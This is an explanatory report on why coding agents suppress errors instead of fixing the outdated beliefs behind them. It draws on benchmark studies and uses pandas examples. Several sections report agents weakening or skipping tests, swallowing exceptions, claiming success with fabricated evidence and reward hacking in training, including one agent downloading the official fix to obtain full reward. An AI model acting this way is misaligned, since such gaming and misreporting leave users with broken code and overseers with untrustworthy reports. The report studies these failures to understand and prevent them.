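# How coding agents silence errors instead of correcting the mistaken belief behind them

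## Errors that agents learn from training data, and the signals that expose them

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project in a loop. It reads a request and some of the project's files, edits code, runs a command, and uses the output to choose the next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. Unlike a model that only writes code into a chat window, an agent can check within seconds whether its code runs.

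Some of an agent's mistakes are slips of logic or typing, and others come from its training. For example, a model may call a function that its maintainers deleted years ago, and it will tend to do so wherever the function would be useful. This report calls the mistake in the code an inherited error and the false or outdated belief behind it a misconception, where "belief" means a steady tendency to write code as if something were true. One misconception can put the same error into thirty files, and fixing one file doesn't fix the others.

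A signal is any visible indication to the agent or a person that something is wrong, such as an exception (the error that stops a running program), a warning, a type error, a failed install or a failing test. An inherited error is loud if it produces a signal when someone builds, runs or tests the code, and silent if it produces none, so that the code appears to work. An agent can turn a loud error into a silent one by removing the signal without correcting the mistaken belief behind it.

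### Why models hold outdated beliefs

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date. *FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the documented knowledge cutoffs of several models, including late September 2024 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and January 2025 for the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's knowledge was therefore about ten months out of date at release, and the gap grew for as long as people used it.

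The libraries of ready-made code that most programs use keep changing. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine learning library. In August 2019, PyTorch's maintainers deprecated the function `torch.gels`, meaning that they marked it for eventual removal and named a replacement, `torch.lstsq`. In June 2021, they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

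A deprecated function usually keeps working for a while, so developers have little reason to update code that calls it. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, tested calls to 830 deprecated functions, classes and methods from 33 libraries against successive releases. In 68.6% of cases, the call still ran for at least a while after the deprecation notice. Earlier research reviewed in *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that Java developers largely ignored deprecation warnings and never updated most of their deprecated calls. The old calls therefore stay in the public repositories that models learn from.

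Models can repeat old code even when its replacement is more common. Old code is more common almost by definition when the change came after the training cutoff, but not always when the change is older. Wang and colleagues searched open-source Python code for 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements. Models still produced the deprecated functions, even though the researchers collected 19,103 pieces of code that used the replacement and only 9,022 that used the deprecated one.

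### How often models write outdated code

Wang and colleagues built their experiment from that same collection. They cut each piece of code off just before the line with the call in question, which gave 28,125 unfinished fragments, and had seven models write the next line. The models are from 2024 or earlier, GPT-3.5 being the best known, so the numbers are history by now. The measure was

deprecated usage rate = D / (D + R)

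where D counts the completions that call the deprecated function and R those that call its replacement. Completions that call something else drop out, and those were the great majority: only 9% to 23% of completions contained either function. Among the rest, the rate lay between 25% and 38%, depending on the model. For GPT-3.5 that works out at about five deprecated calls in every hundred completions.

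The rate depended heavily on the surrounding code. The models chose the old call 70% to 90% of the time in fragments that originally used it, and 9% to 18% of the time in fragments that originally used the new one. Part of the higher figure may not be error, since some of that code presumably targeted versions in which the old call was right. But the finding is still a problem for agents because they mostly work inside existing projects, where nearby old code makes them more likely to write old calls.

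The researchers name two causes: the training data contains deprecated calls, and the models have no knowledge of deprecation when they write code. They also found that deprecated calls were more common where little except a function's location had changed. The rate was about 50% to 70% for PyTorch, whose linear-algebra functions had moved to a new module with the same arguments, and 20% or less for the numerical library NumPy. *APILOT* (Bai, Xuan and colleagues, 2024), published the same year, reports a rate of 28.78% for deprecated functions across seven models, and 53.36% for functions that maintainers had since altered or removed.

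Later studies ran the code instead of only reading it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems, each tied to a stated version of a Python library. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved about half. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, inside the training window of most of the models. The models had therefore probably seen the right usage but failed to distinguish it from usage in other versions, a problem that a later training cutoff would not fix.

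Telling the model what has changed is also not enough. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes newer than their training data, and described each change in the prompt. The models, all from older families such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, adopted the change at least partly in 74.64% of cases, but only 42.55% of that code ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, 66.36% ran. Falling back on the old function accounted for 16.4% of the failures to adopt a change, while plain omission accounted for 42.1%.

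In the newest count, *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 generated files that use LangChain, AutoGen and similar frameworks for building applications on language models. They found at least one faulty import (a line that loads a library or part of one) in 84 of the files. That figure may not generalize, because they picked these frameworks for how fast they change, and the models behind the files included Mistral and DeepSeek rather than the strongest available. Of the 228 errors, 93 were wrong paths to things that do exist and 17 were deprecated imports. Most of the others were imports that the model forgot or invented, so at most about half of the errors look like outdated knowledge.

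Majdoub and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, whose reported training cutoff is August 2025, write one small LangChain program, and three of its imports did not match the library's current layout. One program is too few to estimate an error rate, but it shows that models newer than GPT-3.5 still make this error. None of these studies tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the older percentages are not a reliable forecast for those models.

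### The running example: a method that pandas removed

pandas is a Python library for working with tables, known as data frames. Suppose an agent has to add a row to the data frame `df`, and believes that data frames have an `append` method. It writes:

```python
df = df.append(row, ignore_index=True)
```

For years this was correct. The developers deprecated the method in version 1.4.0, as pandas' *What’s new in 1.4.0 (January 22, 2022)* records, and removed it in version 2.0.0, according to pandas' *What’s new in 2.0.0 (April 3, 2023)*. Both sets of release notes direct users to `pandas.concat`. Whether the line is an error therefore depends on the installed version:

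- Before 1.4, the line runs and prints nothing.
- From 1.4 until 2.0, it runs and prints a `FutureWarning` that names the replacement.
- From 2.0 on, it stops the program with an `AttributeError`. Built In's *How to Fix AttributeError* gives the wording: 'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'append'.

The correct repair is:

```python
df = pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([row])], ignore_index=True)
```

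`concat` joins a list of data frames, so the single row has to be converted to a data frame first. An agent that only changes the function name to `concat` can introduce a new bug. If `row` is a pandas Series (a labelled sequence of values), `concat` accepts it unconverted and stacks its values in an extra column without raising an exception.

The repaired line works on both old and new versions of pandas. The developer alexcjohnson (2023), in *Px pandas2*, made the same repair in an open-source project and noted that `pd.concat` has existed since at least version 0.13.

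The removal happened well over a year before the training cutoffs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. If a model of that generation still writes `append`, its cutoff doesn't explain the error. Older code in its training data is a more likely reason. How often the newest models make this error is an open question. The case is useful because the release notes document every stage of it.

### What each signal can reveal

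A type error, in the table below, is a report from a type checker, a program that examines code without running it. (Python's own `TypeError` is an exception.)

| Signal | What it can expose | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | A call to something that the installed version lacks | A call that still runs but now gives a different result; any line that the run never reaches |
| Warning | A call that works today and will stop working | A change that the maintainers did not announce in the code |
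| Type error | A missing method or a wrong argument, even in code that no one has run | A wrong value of the right type; code without type information |
| Failed install | A package or version that does not exist | Every mistake in how the code uses the package |
| Failing test | A wrong result, even when nothing crashes | Any behavior that no test covers |

An exception is the hardest signal to overlook, but it describes a symptom, and the hint that comes with it can mislead. In *has the pandas append methods syntax changed*, a programmer writing as NeedsToKnow (2023) called `append` on a data frame under pandas 2.0.1 and got an `AttributeError` with the hint "Did you mean: '_append'?" The programmer took the suggestion and the code ran, but the belief that data frames grow by appending remained. A leading underscore marks a Python method as internal, so the maintainers can change or remove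 `_append` without notice.

Warnings are easier to miss. Python has several categories of them, and the pandas developers describe a `FutureWarning` as "more visible" than a `DeprecationWarning`. A warning also covers only a specific problem. According to the pandas reference entry, `append` returns a new data frame, so an agent that writes `df.append(row)` without assigning the result to `df` loses the row. The warning in version 1.4 concerns only the method's future, not the lost row.

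Some library changes raise no exception in any version. Before version 2.0, the pandas function `to_datetime`, which converts text into dates, inferred the format of each entry separately. It read "13-01-2000" as 13 January, but a following "12-01-2000" as 1 December. Version 2.0 applies the first entry's format to all of them, so it reads the second as 12 January. The same release changed `read_csv`, which loads a table from a file, to treat the word "None" as a missing value by default. Code that looks for that word in a column of allergies, for example, now finds a missing value and keeps running, so the inherited error is silent even though the agent did nothing to suppress it.

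A call can behave differently from what a library's source code suggests, so reading the source doesn't replace running the call. He and Xiao describe a SciPy function whose definition disappeared in version 1.8.0, while the old call kept working through a compatibility mechanism. They also found a call in the Gensim library that failed from version 1.0.0 on, although its definition stayed in the source until 4.0.0.

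Tests can catch errors that running the code does not reveal. One of the GitChameleon problems asks for a violin plot made with version 0.13.0 of the library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini used a deprecated parameter, and the test failed with a message that named the two parameters to use instead. When Misra and colleagues returned the error output of a visible test to the models, success on the hidden tests, which the models could not see and which decided the score, rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Success on the visible tests rose more. GPT-4.1 went from 49.1% to 76.8% on the visible tests and from 48.5% to 63.4% on the hidden ones. Because of this gap, the disappearance of an error message is weaker evidence of a correct repair than it looks. The gap does not prove that the model cheated, since an honest repair can also fit the one visible case and miss the others.

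Access to tools also does not always improve an agent's results. In the same study, Claude Code, with terminal and internet access, solved 48.8% of the problems, the same share that its underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved without tools.

Code from 2026 agents almost always runs, but that shows little about whether its output is right. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on an office-software exam. Between 98% and 99% of their code ran, yet the better agent earned only 68.8% of the credit. The agents lost points on details such as style names, color values and chart layouts, where mistakes don't raise exceptions. The tasks did not involve outdated libraries, so the result doesn't measure how often agents repeat errors learned from training data.

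### Correct, report or silence

An agent that meets a signal has three responses open to it.

The agent can correct the error by replacing the mistaken belief and repairing all the code that depends on it. In the pandas case, the agent looks up what happened to `append`, learns that `concat` replaced it, and changes every call on a data frame. It leaves calls to the `append` method of ordinary Python lists alone, since that method still works. The new belief lasts only while it is in the agent's context. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that tools that detect and replace deprecated calls leave the model's outdated knowledge unchanged. The agent may therefore start its next session with the same misconception.

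The agent can report the error, leaving the signal in place and telling a person what failed and what it knows about the cause. This is the right response when the faulty call is in someone else's package, or when the repair needs a decision the agent has no authority to make.

The agent can instead silence the error by making a change that stops the signal from being raised or seen but leaves its cause in place. This counts as silencing whatever the motive. The programmer who switched to `_append` wanted working code and was not trying to hide anything.

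Silencing takes four main forms. The agent can suppress a warning or switch off a check, often with a suppression marker, which is a comment or setting that stops a compiler, type checker or linter (a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code) from reporting a problem. It can wrap the failing call in a broad exception handler, which catches nearly every kind of error, and substitute a value such as an empty data frame. It can pin pandas to a version below 2.0, in which the outdated call still works. Or it can edit the failing test so that it passes with the code's existing behavior.

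## Finding out what is wrong, and why agents skip this step

An agent can correct an error only if it knows the cause. The pandas `AttributeError` could mean that the agent misremembers the library, that the machine has the wrong version of pandas, or that the program should never have reached the failing line.

Diagnosis means finding out what is wrong before editing anything. The agent reproduces the error, states the belief the failing line depends on, checks that belief against the installed software, and decides what is at fault.

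### The diagnosis, step by step

To reproduce an error, the agent writes the smallest script or test that triggers it every time. For the pandas error, the script only needs to build a one-row data frame and call `append` on it. If that script runs without an error, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a second Python installation that only the project's tests use.

A test that reproduces a bug can still be too weak to guide the repair. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) examines tests that agents write to reproduce reported bugs. Such a test is usually considered good if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the correct repair, but many tests that meet this standard also pass on wrong repairs. For example, a bug in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, dropped the brackets around certain denominators, which changed the meaning of the printed formula. A repair that rewrote the input and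 left the fault in place passed a test that only required the output to differ from the known wrong text, but failed one that required the exact correct output.

The researchers had a language model write plausible but wrong repairs for each bug, some of which only suppressed the symptom. They called a test lax if at least 20.2% of these repairs passed it while failing the project's own test, and rigorous if fewer did. They gave the tests to an agent running on GPT-5-mini. Rigorous tests raised the share of solved tasks from 67.3% to 75.8%. Lax tests left it at 69.5%, and tests that rejected even the correct repair lowered it from 44.5% to 40.9%.

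For the pandas error, a lax test checks only that the line no longer raises an `AttributeError`. Adding a broad exception handler is enough to pass it. A rigorous test checks that the resulting data frame contains the new row, with each value in the right column.

The agent should also write the test before the repair. When the GPT-5-mini agent wrote them together, both were wrong in 19.9% of tasks, almost twice the 10.6% expected if the mistakes were independent. The researchers infer that the agent misread the intended behavior once and repeated the mistake in both.

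Next, the agent writes down what must be true for the failing line to work. In the running example, that is "in the installed version of pandas, data frames have a method called `append`". *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt for this step, which requires the agent to name the cause as a falsifiable claim about specific lines before editing them. The prompt also forbids ignoring exceptions, covering up a bad result with a default value or special-casing the failing example. A vague diagnosis such as "pandas compatibility problem" rules nothing out, because it is as consistent with pinning the pandas version as with repairing the code.

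A written diagnosis can improve an agent's output even when it is wrong. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), researchers gave repair agents a chain of suspected causes for each bug, and SWE-agent running Qwen3.5 produced 282 patches instead of 110. But in a sample the researchers inspected by hand, about half of the chains contained no cause near the fault. Better results after a diagnosis are therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, and the agent still has to check it.

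For the pandas belief, the check takes a few lines:

```python
import sys
import pandas as pd

print(sys.executable)                   # the Python installation in use
print(pd.__version__)                   # the pandas version it loads
print(hasattr(pd.DataFrame, "append"))  # False from version 2.0 on
```

The agent has to run this in the same environment as the failing code, because one machine can hold several copies of pandas. If the last line prints `False`, the belief is false for this project, whatever the model learned in training. The agent can then find the reason and the replacement in the release notes. It should read the documentation for the installed version, because the newest pages may describe functions that this version lacks.

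Looking up a function's name is not enough when the function still exists but its behavior has changed. An agent that believes `to_datetime` infers each date's format separately has to call it on a few ambiguous dates and look at the result.

### What is at fault, and how to respond

Once the agent has checked the belief, it can decide where the fault is. "Program" in the table means a mistake in code whose assumptions about the library are right.

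| At fault | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The agent assumes that data frames still have `append` | Replace the belief and repair all the code that depends on it |
| Program | The code calls `concat` properly but never stores the result | Repair the line where the program first goes wrong |
| Test | A test demands the `FutureWarning` that `append` printed in pandas 1.4 and 1.5 | Change the test, give the release notes as the reason and tell a person |
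| Environment | The project requires pandas 2, but the tests run with pandas 1.3 | Install the required version, or report the mismatch |
| Data | An input file lacks a column that the program needs | Obtain a correct file or report the gap, without inventing values |

An agent should suspect the test or the environment only when it has evidence, but either can be at fault. Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Final Code*, studied eight agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. They reviewed 56 failed attempts whose logs showed no ordinary Python error. In 34 of them the tests had never run, and in 10 the code had passed every test but the benchmark still recorded a failure. All eight agents failed three tasks that no change to the program could have solved, because the benchmark itself had bugs, which its maintainers confirmed.

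Sometimes there is nothing to fix. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a benchmark of issues that had already been resolved, where the right response is to leave the code alone. Even strong agents frequently edited it. An agent that tried to reproduce the error first would see that it no longer occurs.

### A test of correction

An agent that has corrected its mistaken belief should also fix other code that depends on that belief, even if the code produced no error or warning. Checking for those fixes is a stronger test of correction than checking that the original error message is gone.

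Suppose a project calls `append` on a data frame in a function that the tests cover and in a yearly export script that no test runs. The agent sees only the failure in the function. If it has corrected its belief that data frames have this method, it looks for other calls and fixes the export script too, or reports it if the task doesn't allow wider edits. If it has only wrapped the failing call in an exception handler, the export script will crash the next time it runs. An agent that also changes `append` calls on ordinary lists, which still work, has replaced a word throughout the project without understanding what changed.

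We don't know how often agents pass this test. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the larger study of failed runs described below measured it. In individual cases, some agents have passed and others have failed. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports a success on a flaw in the code that decides which users may perform an action. While repairing a vulnerability disclosed in 2023, some models also protected a related deletion path with the same flaw, although nobody had told them to look at it. The project didn't release its own patch for that path until June 2026.

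*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of bugs that need edits in several places, describes a failure in which agents changed how a program represented certain keys but left unedited a file that still assumed the old representation. The omission is the same as when an outdated assumption comes from training data, although here the agents' own edit made the assumption outdated.

People make this mistake too. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) describes Linux kernel security patches that updated some of a group of similar components and missed the others. A study of agents on this test would therefore need to give human developers the same tasks before attributing the failures to how models work.

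### When agents go wrong, and how often they recover

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, traced how command-line agents fail. They collected 3,843 complete trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's run) on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal tasks. To compare agents fairly, they kept the 89 tasks with runs from all 21 combinations of seven models and three agent programs. That left 1,794 usable trajectories, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and human annotators checked them against the trajectories and decided the final labels.

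In each failed run, the researchers looked for the decisive error, the one that caused the run to fail. They call an error epistemic if the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information that would have prevented it. Epistemic errors made up 57.9% of decisive errors. The largest group, 30.7% of all decisive errors, was false premises, where the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. In another 14.9%, the agent neglected a stated requirement. Lack of knowledge or skill caused 32.8% of decisive errors, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest.

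In one example, an agent running Gemini tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The command failed with a "not found" error, which meant only that `sudo` was missing. The agent thought it lacked permission and created the folder in the wrong place.

Inherited errors are hard to place in this scheme. Zhao and colleagues classify missing knowledge of a programming interface as a lack of competence. An agent that calls `append` under pandas 2 does lack that knowledge, but it also acts on a false assumption that it could have caught with one command. The 57.9% therefore doesn't estimate how many errors come from outdated training data. It does suggest that the checking step above would resolve many failures without any new knowledge in the model.

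Decisive errors come early. Half had occurred by step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. In the median run, the researchers placed the point after which the agent never got back on course at about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project folder at step 2, and the command failed without a message. The agent built a whole website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23.

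Agents usually have little time to recover. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, although it was more than ten steps in 239 runs. The researchers identified the point of no return in hindsight, so it shows when agents stopped recovering rather than when recovery became impossible.

Agents do recover from many errors. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% (about 433) contained at least one error that the agent overcame. Zhao and colleagues give no overall recovery rate, but if all 1,184 failed runs also contained an error, about 27% of the runs with an error succeeded. This rough estimate counts runs rather than individual errors, so it leaves out errors that an agent repaired before failing for another reason.

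Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, in 74% and 72% of cases. But the agent acted on at least one signal before the point of no return in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap must come from timing, because in many failed runs the first signal arrived after that point. The comparison also can't show that acting on a signal caused success, since easier tasks may produce clearer signals.

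In 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem after the point of no return. These accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point of no return. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and no combination of model and agent program solved more than 45% of the tasks. The rates for today's agents may differ considerably.

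Chen and colleagues provide earlier evidence from 3,977 trajectories dated October 2024 to January 2025. Agents solved about the same share of tasks whether they met at least one Python error (54.6%) or none (54.4%). But the success rate fell as errors accumulated, from 58.6% with one or two errors to 37.2% with 11 to 15 and 22.6% with more than 20. Hard tasks produce more errors, so the decline doesn't prove that the errors themselves caused the failures.

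The researchers also counted how often the same error message returned within a task, and treated a low rate as a sign that agents could resolve that kind of error. `AttributeError`, the exception that the outdated `append` call raises, was the third most common type, but only 13.75% of distinct `AttributeError` messages returned. However, a message also stops appearing if the agent has caught the exception or pinned the library, so this measure counts silenced errors as resolved.

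Few of the error messages that agents saw while working reappeared when the benchmark ran its own tests. The published table adds up to 51 such matches, while the test logs of 1,521 of the 1,832 unresolved attempts contained a parsing or runtime error. Most of the final failures therefore involved errors that the agent had not seen while working. Silencing errors could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary bugs in code that the agent never ran.

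### Does training reward silencing?

Many coding models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how this works for repairs in whole software projects. The agent gets an old copy of a project and a description of a problem. The reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old copy and pass after the correct repair. Training reinforces whatever passes those tests, whether or not it solves the problem. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing the intended task.

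If an exception handler that returns an empty data frame passes the hidden tests in training, it gets the same reward as a proper switch to `concat`. It is unclear how often this happens and how much of the silencing in ordinary use it explains.

In *FrogNano*, a Microsoft Research paper, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) audited a model trained in this way. They trained a small coding model with 4 billion parameters on about 1,500 synthetic tasks, using only reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on passing the tests. They then searched the model's runs on SWE-bench Verified for reward hacking, so the audit covers its behavior in an evaluation, not the attempts that training rewarded.

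Five of the audit's categories bear directly on silencing:

- Weakening a graded test: the agent removes or relaxes a check in a test file that the evaluation will overwrite. This reveals an attempt but can't change the score.
- Weakening an unprotected test: the agent makes the same change in a file that the evaluation leaves alone, so the change can hide a failure.
- Skipping a test: the agent marks an existing test so that it doesn't run, or so that its failure counts as expected.
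- Narrow special case: the agent adds a branch for a particular value, which steers the reported example around the faulty logic.
- Broad exception swallowing: the agent adds a handler that suppresses the reported failure and leaves its cause in place. A narrow handler that fits the cause doesn't count.

Editing a test can be a legitimate change rather than a hack. In one SymPy task, the official fix removed an exception that an existing test required. An agent that rewrote the test to expect the new result had adapted it correctly.

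Automatic rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs as suspicious, and language models then judged each flagged run. An appendix reports confirmed attempts in 31 of the 546, or 1.2% of all runs, but the main text gives 2.5% and a chart caption gives 3.07%. The main text also says the evaluation blocked every attempt, but the appendix includes a case labeled effective, in which the agent downloaded the official fix for a Django bug from GitHub, submitted the same change and received full reward. The audit supports an estimate of one to three attempts per hundred runs, mostly weakened tests, but not the claim that none succeeded.

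This figure also doesn't measure how often agents silence errors, because the audit has no category for suppressed warnings or pinned versions. It counts an exception handler only if the handler hides the failure that the task describes, so it excludes cases where an agent writes an outdated call itself and then wraps it in a handler.

Hacking stayed at or below 3.0% during training, while the share of solved tasks rose from 49.1% to 61.5%. This is mild evidence against a strong version of the explanation, in which rewarding passed tests steadily teaches shortcuts, because hacking should then have become more common. The evidence is limited because the comparison starts after the first round of training and so lacks an untrained baseline. Also, if training blocked test edits as the evaluation did, those edits earned no reward, so training would not have reinforced them.

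More direct experiments train models in settings that reward shortcuts. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes such training for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers measured hacking before and after training on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. They conclude that character training, which is meant to give a model stable values, does not prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sets out a design with two graders. A lenient grader sets the reward and a strict one audits the same code, so a gap between their pass rates shows that the model was rewarded for code that doesn't solve the task. Neither experiment involves outdated library calls, so the link from reward hacking in general to silencing an inherited error remains a plausible inference.

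### Do instructions, cost or distrust explain it?

A request such as "get this working" describes the symptom to remove but not its cause, so an agent that takes it literally has done what was asked once the program runs. On the benchmark of resolved issues, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* reports that agents made fewer needless edits when the instructions explicitly mentioned the option of making no change. But they also left partly repaired code alone when it still needed work. This is evidence that agents depend heavily on how a task is worded, though it only concerns needless edits. The discussion of editing failing tests covers how prompt wording affects tampering with tests.

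Another possible reason is the amount of work a proper fix takes. Pinning pandas takes one line, while replacing `append` may mean editing thirty files. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* is a programmer's account of working mainly with Claude Code. When the agent found a root cause, it often said that fixing it would be a lot of work and that it would rather make the simplest fix. The programmer suspects that models learn this habit from real software projects, where deadlines favor quick patches. That is a guess based on one project, and an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior.

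The FrogNano training shows how cost can enter the reward itself. From the third round on, Kim and colleagues reduced the reward for long solutions. A successful run of *n* tokens (the word fragments that a model generates) earned

R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N

where N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. A thorough repair that used twice the allowance would earn about 0.69α less than a short patch that passed the same tests. The researchers introduced the penalty to control the length and expense of runs, and did not test whether it encouraged silencing. They did find that, in failures from step 80 onward, the model almost always submitted a patch that it had acknowledged to be incomplete, often after judging the task too hard. These were the rarest failures.

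Some evidence suggests that agents don't skip diagnosis just to save effort. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 12 tasks that needed only a small patch but that no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in 10 of the 12 cases they treated the symptom or misjudged how far the repair should reach. One bug in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution when a program saved and reloaded it. The official repair changed three lines in the code that saves the figure, while the agent edited four files in the code that displays it. Treating the symptom took a larger change than fixing the cause, so a wish to save effort can't explain the agent's repair. The researchers chose these tasks because every agent had failed them, so the results don't show how common the pattern is.

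A model may also distrust facts that are newer than its training data. It might treat an unfamiliar version number as a typo, and the section on pins describes an agent that rejected a correct one. There is little general evidence of this. Ashik and colleagues described new library changes in the prompt, and models fell back on the old function in only about 4% of all cases. Even those cases may reflect habit rather than distrust. Zhao and colleagues attributed 4.1% of the decisive errors they classified to continuing despite contrary evidence, but they did not examine whether that evidence was newer than the model.

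Distrust is also a poor explanation for the running example, because the removal of `append` is not new to models such as GPT-5. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving an agent the same kind of error for library changes made before and after its cutoff. If the agent silenced more of the errors from later changes, that would support distrust.

### Agents that never find the cause

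Agents often fail to find the cause of an error, whereas explanations based on effort or reward best fit agents that have found the cause and then take a shortcut. Among FrogNano's failures in which the reported problem remained, Kim and colleagues attribute 38.8% to repairing the wrong cause or the wrong layer of the program, and 14.1% to misunderstanding a programming interface. An agent that has misdiagnosed an error may add an exception handler because it believes the exception is the problem.

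*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports how often patches for security vulnerabilities repaired only the symptom, based on manual review. Of 153 patches from Codex, 119 repaired the root cause and 34 (22%) only the symptom. Kumushi, a repair system built around root-cause analysis, produced 23 symptom repairs among 152 patches (15%). The difference in root-cause repairs between the two tools was not statistically significant. Vulnerabilities also differ from outdated library calls, for which the release notes often name the replacement.

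A person who runs an agent can tell a misdiagnosis from a deliberate shortcut by requiring the agent to state the cause of the error before it edits. If the stated cause is wrong, the agent needs a better way to check its belief. If the agent correctly names the removed method but still pins pandas to an older version, more information about pandas won't help, and the person has to specify in the instructions whether pinning is acceptable.

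## Suppressing warnings and switching off checks

An agent can often clear a warning or a type error by telling the tool that reports it to stop. Programming tools offer this option because some warnings are wrong. Using it counts as silencing only if the warning was right.

### How to switch off a check

Python 3.8 removed `time.clock`, a function that older programs use to measure running time. Suppose an agent still calls it. The type checker mypy reports that the module `time` has no attribute `clock`, and the agent can hide that report with a suppression marker on the same line:

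```python
start = time.clock()  # type: ignore[attr-defined]
```

The name in brackets limits the marker to one kind of error. Without it, the marker hides every type error on the line. Linters have their own markers, such as Pylint's `# pylint: disable=no-member`.

The agent can also cast the module to an unchecked type:

```python
from typing import Any, cast

start = cast(Any, time).clock()
```

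`Any` makes mypy accept every operation on a value, and the cast has no effect when the program runs. Mypy also stops checking what later code does with the variable `start`. In TypeScript, `as any` has the same effect. A reviewer who searches a change for suppression markers will miss these casts.

A third option is to loosen a setting, here in mypy's configuration file:

```ini
[mypy]
ignore_errors = True
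```

Now mypy reports no type errors anywhere in the project. A C programmer can do something similar by removing `-Werror`, the compiler option that makes a build fail on any warning. The warnings still appear in the build log, but the build succeeds even if nobody reads them.

The marker, the cast and the mypy setting don't change the program's behavior. The call to `time.clock` still stops the program with an `AttributeError` when it runs. The agent has removed the early warning, which matters most for code that the tests never run.

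Warnings that Python prints while a program runs need a different tool, a warning filter:

```python
import warnings

warnings.filterwarnings("ignore")
```

From this point on, Python discards every warning, of any category and from any library, unless later code changes the filters. An agent may add the line to silence one `FutureWarning` from one call, but the line will also hide unrelated warnings that other libraries introduce later.

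| Change | What it hides |
|---|---|
| `# type: ignore[attr-defined]` | One kind of type error on one line |
| `# type: ignore` after a statement | All type errors on that line |
| A cast to `Any` | Type errors in anything the program does with that value |
| A Pylint marker at the top of a file | One kind of linter warning in the whole file |
| `ignore_errors = True` for mypy | All type errors in the project |
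| `warnings.filterwarnings("ignore")` | All Python warnings in the running program |

A wide suppression can hide problems that didn't exist when someone added it. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed Pylint suppression markers through the history of ten open-source Python projects. It found 59 markers that hid more warnings in a later version of a file than in an earlier one, and together they hid at least 184 warnings. Of these markers, 34 covered a whole file and only 4 covered a single line. In the newest versions of the projects, though, only 104 of the 1,873 markers covered a whole file, while 1,027 covered a single line.

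### A later crash or a wrong result now

A suppressed deprecation warning usually does no harm until someone upgrades the library. Then the code raises an exception, as calls to `append` did under pandas 2.0, and whoever encounters it may have to look up the replacement again.

Maintainers plan removals around these warnings. Under the policy in pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)*, an outdated feature first raises a `DeprecationWarning`. In the last minor version before a major release, it raises a `FutureWarning`, and the major release removes it. The developers advise users to upgrade to version 2.3 first and to move to 3.0 only when their code runs without warnings. A program that hides warnings with a global filter meets that condition even if it still contains outdated calls.

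Other warnings concern what the code does today, and suppressing one of those can hide a wrong result. pandas 3 has a clear example in chained assignment, which means changing a data frame through two indexing steps in a row:

```python
df = pd.DataFrame({"foo": [1, 2, 3], "bar": [4, 5, 6]})
df["foo"][df["bar"] > 5] = 100
```

The programmer wants to write 100 into column `foo` wherever `bar` is greater than 5, which is true only in the third row. Python first evaluates `df["foo"]` and then assigns to the result. Before pandas 3.0, that result could be a view, which shares its data with the data frame, or a separate copy, depending on the operation. If it was a view, the assignment changed `df`, as pandas' guide to the new rules, *Copy-on-Write (CoW)*, shows for this example.

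Since pandas 3.0, the result of every indexing step behaves as a copy, so pandas writes the 100 into a temporary column, which Python then discards. Column `foo` still holds 1, 2 and 3, so its sum is 6 instead of 103.

The only sign of trouble is a `ChainedAssignmentError`. Despite the name, the pandas reference entry describes it as a warning, and states that assigning through a chain can never update the original data frame. The warning doesn't stop the program. If the program has already run `warnings.filterwarnings("ignore")`, it finishes normally and reports the wrong sum without showing the warning.

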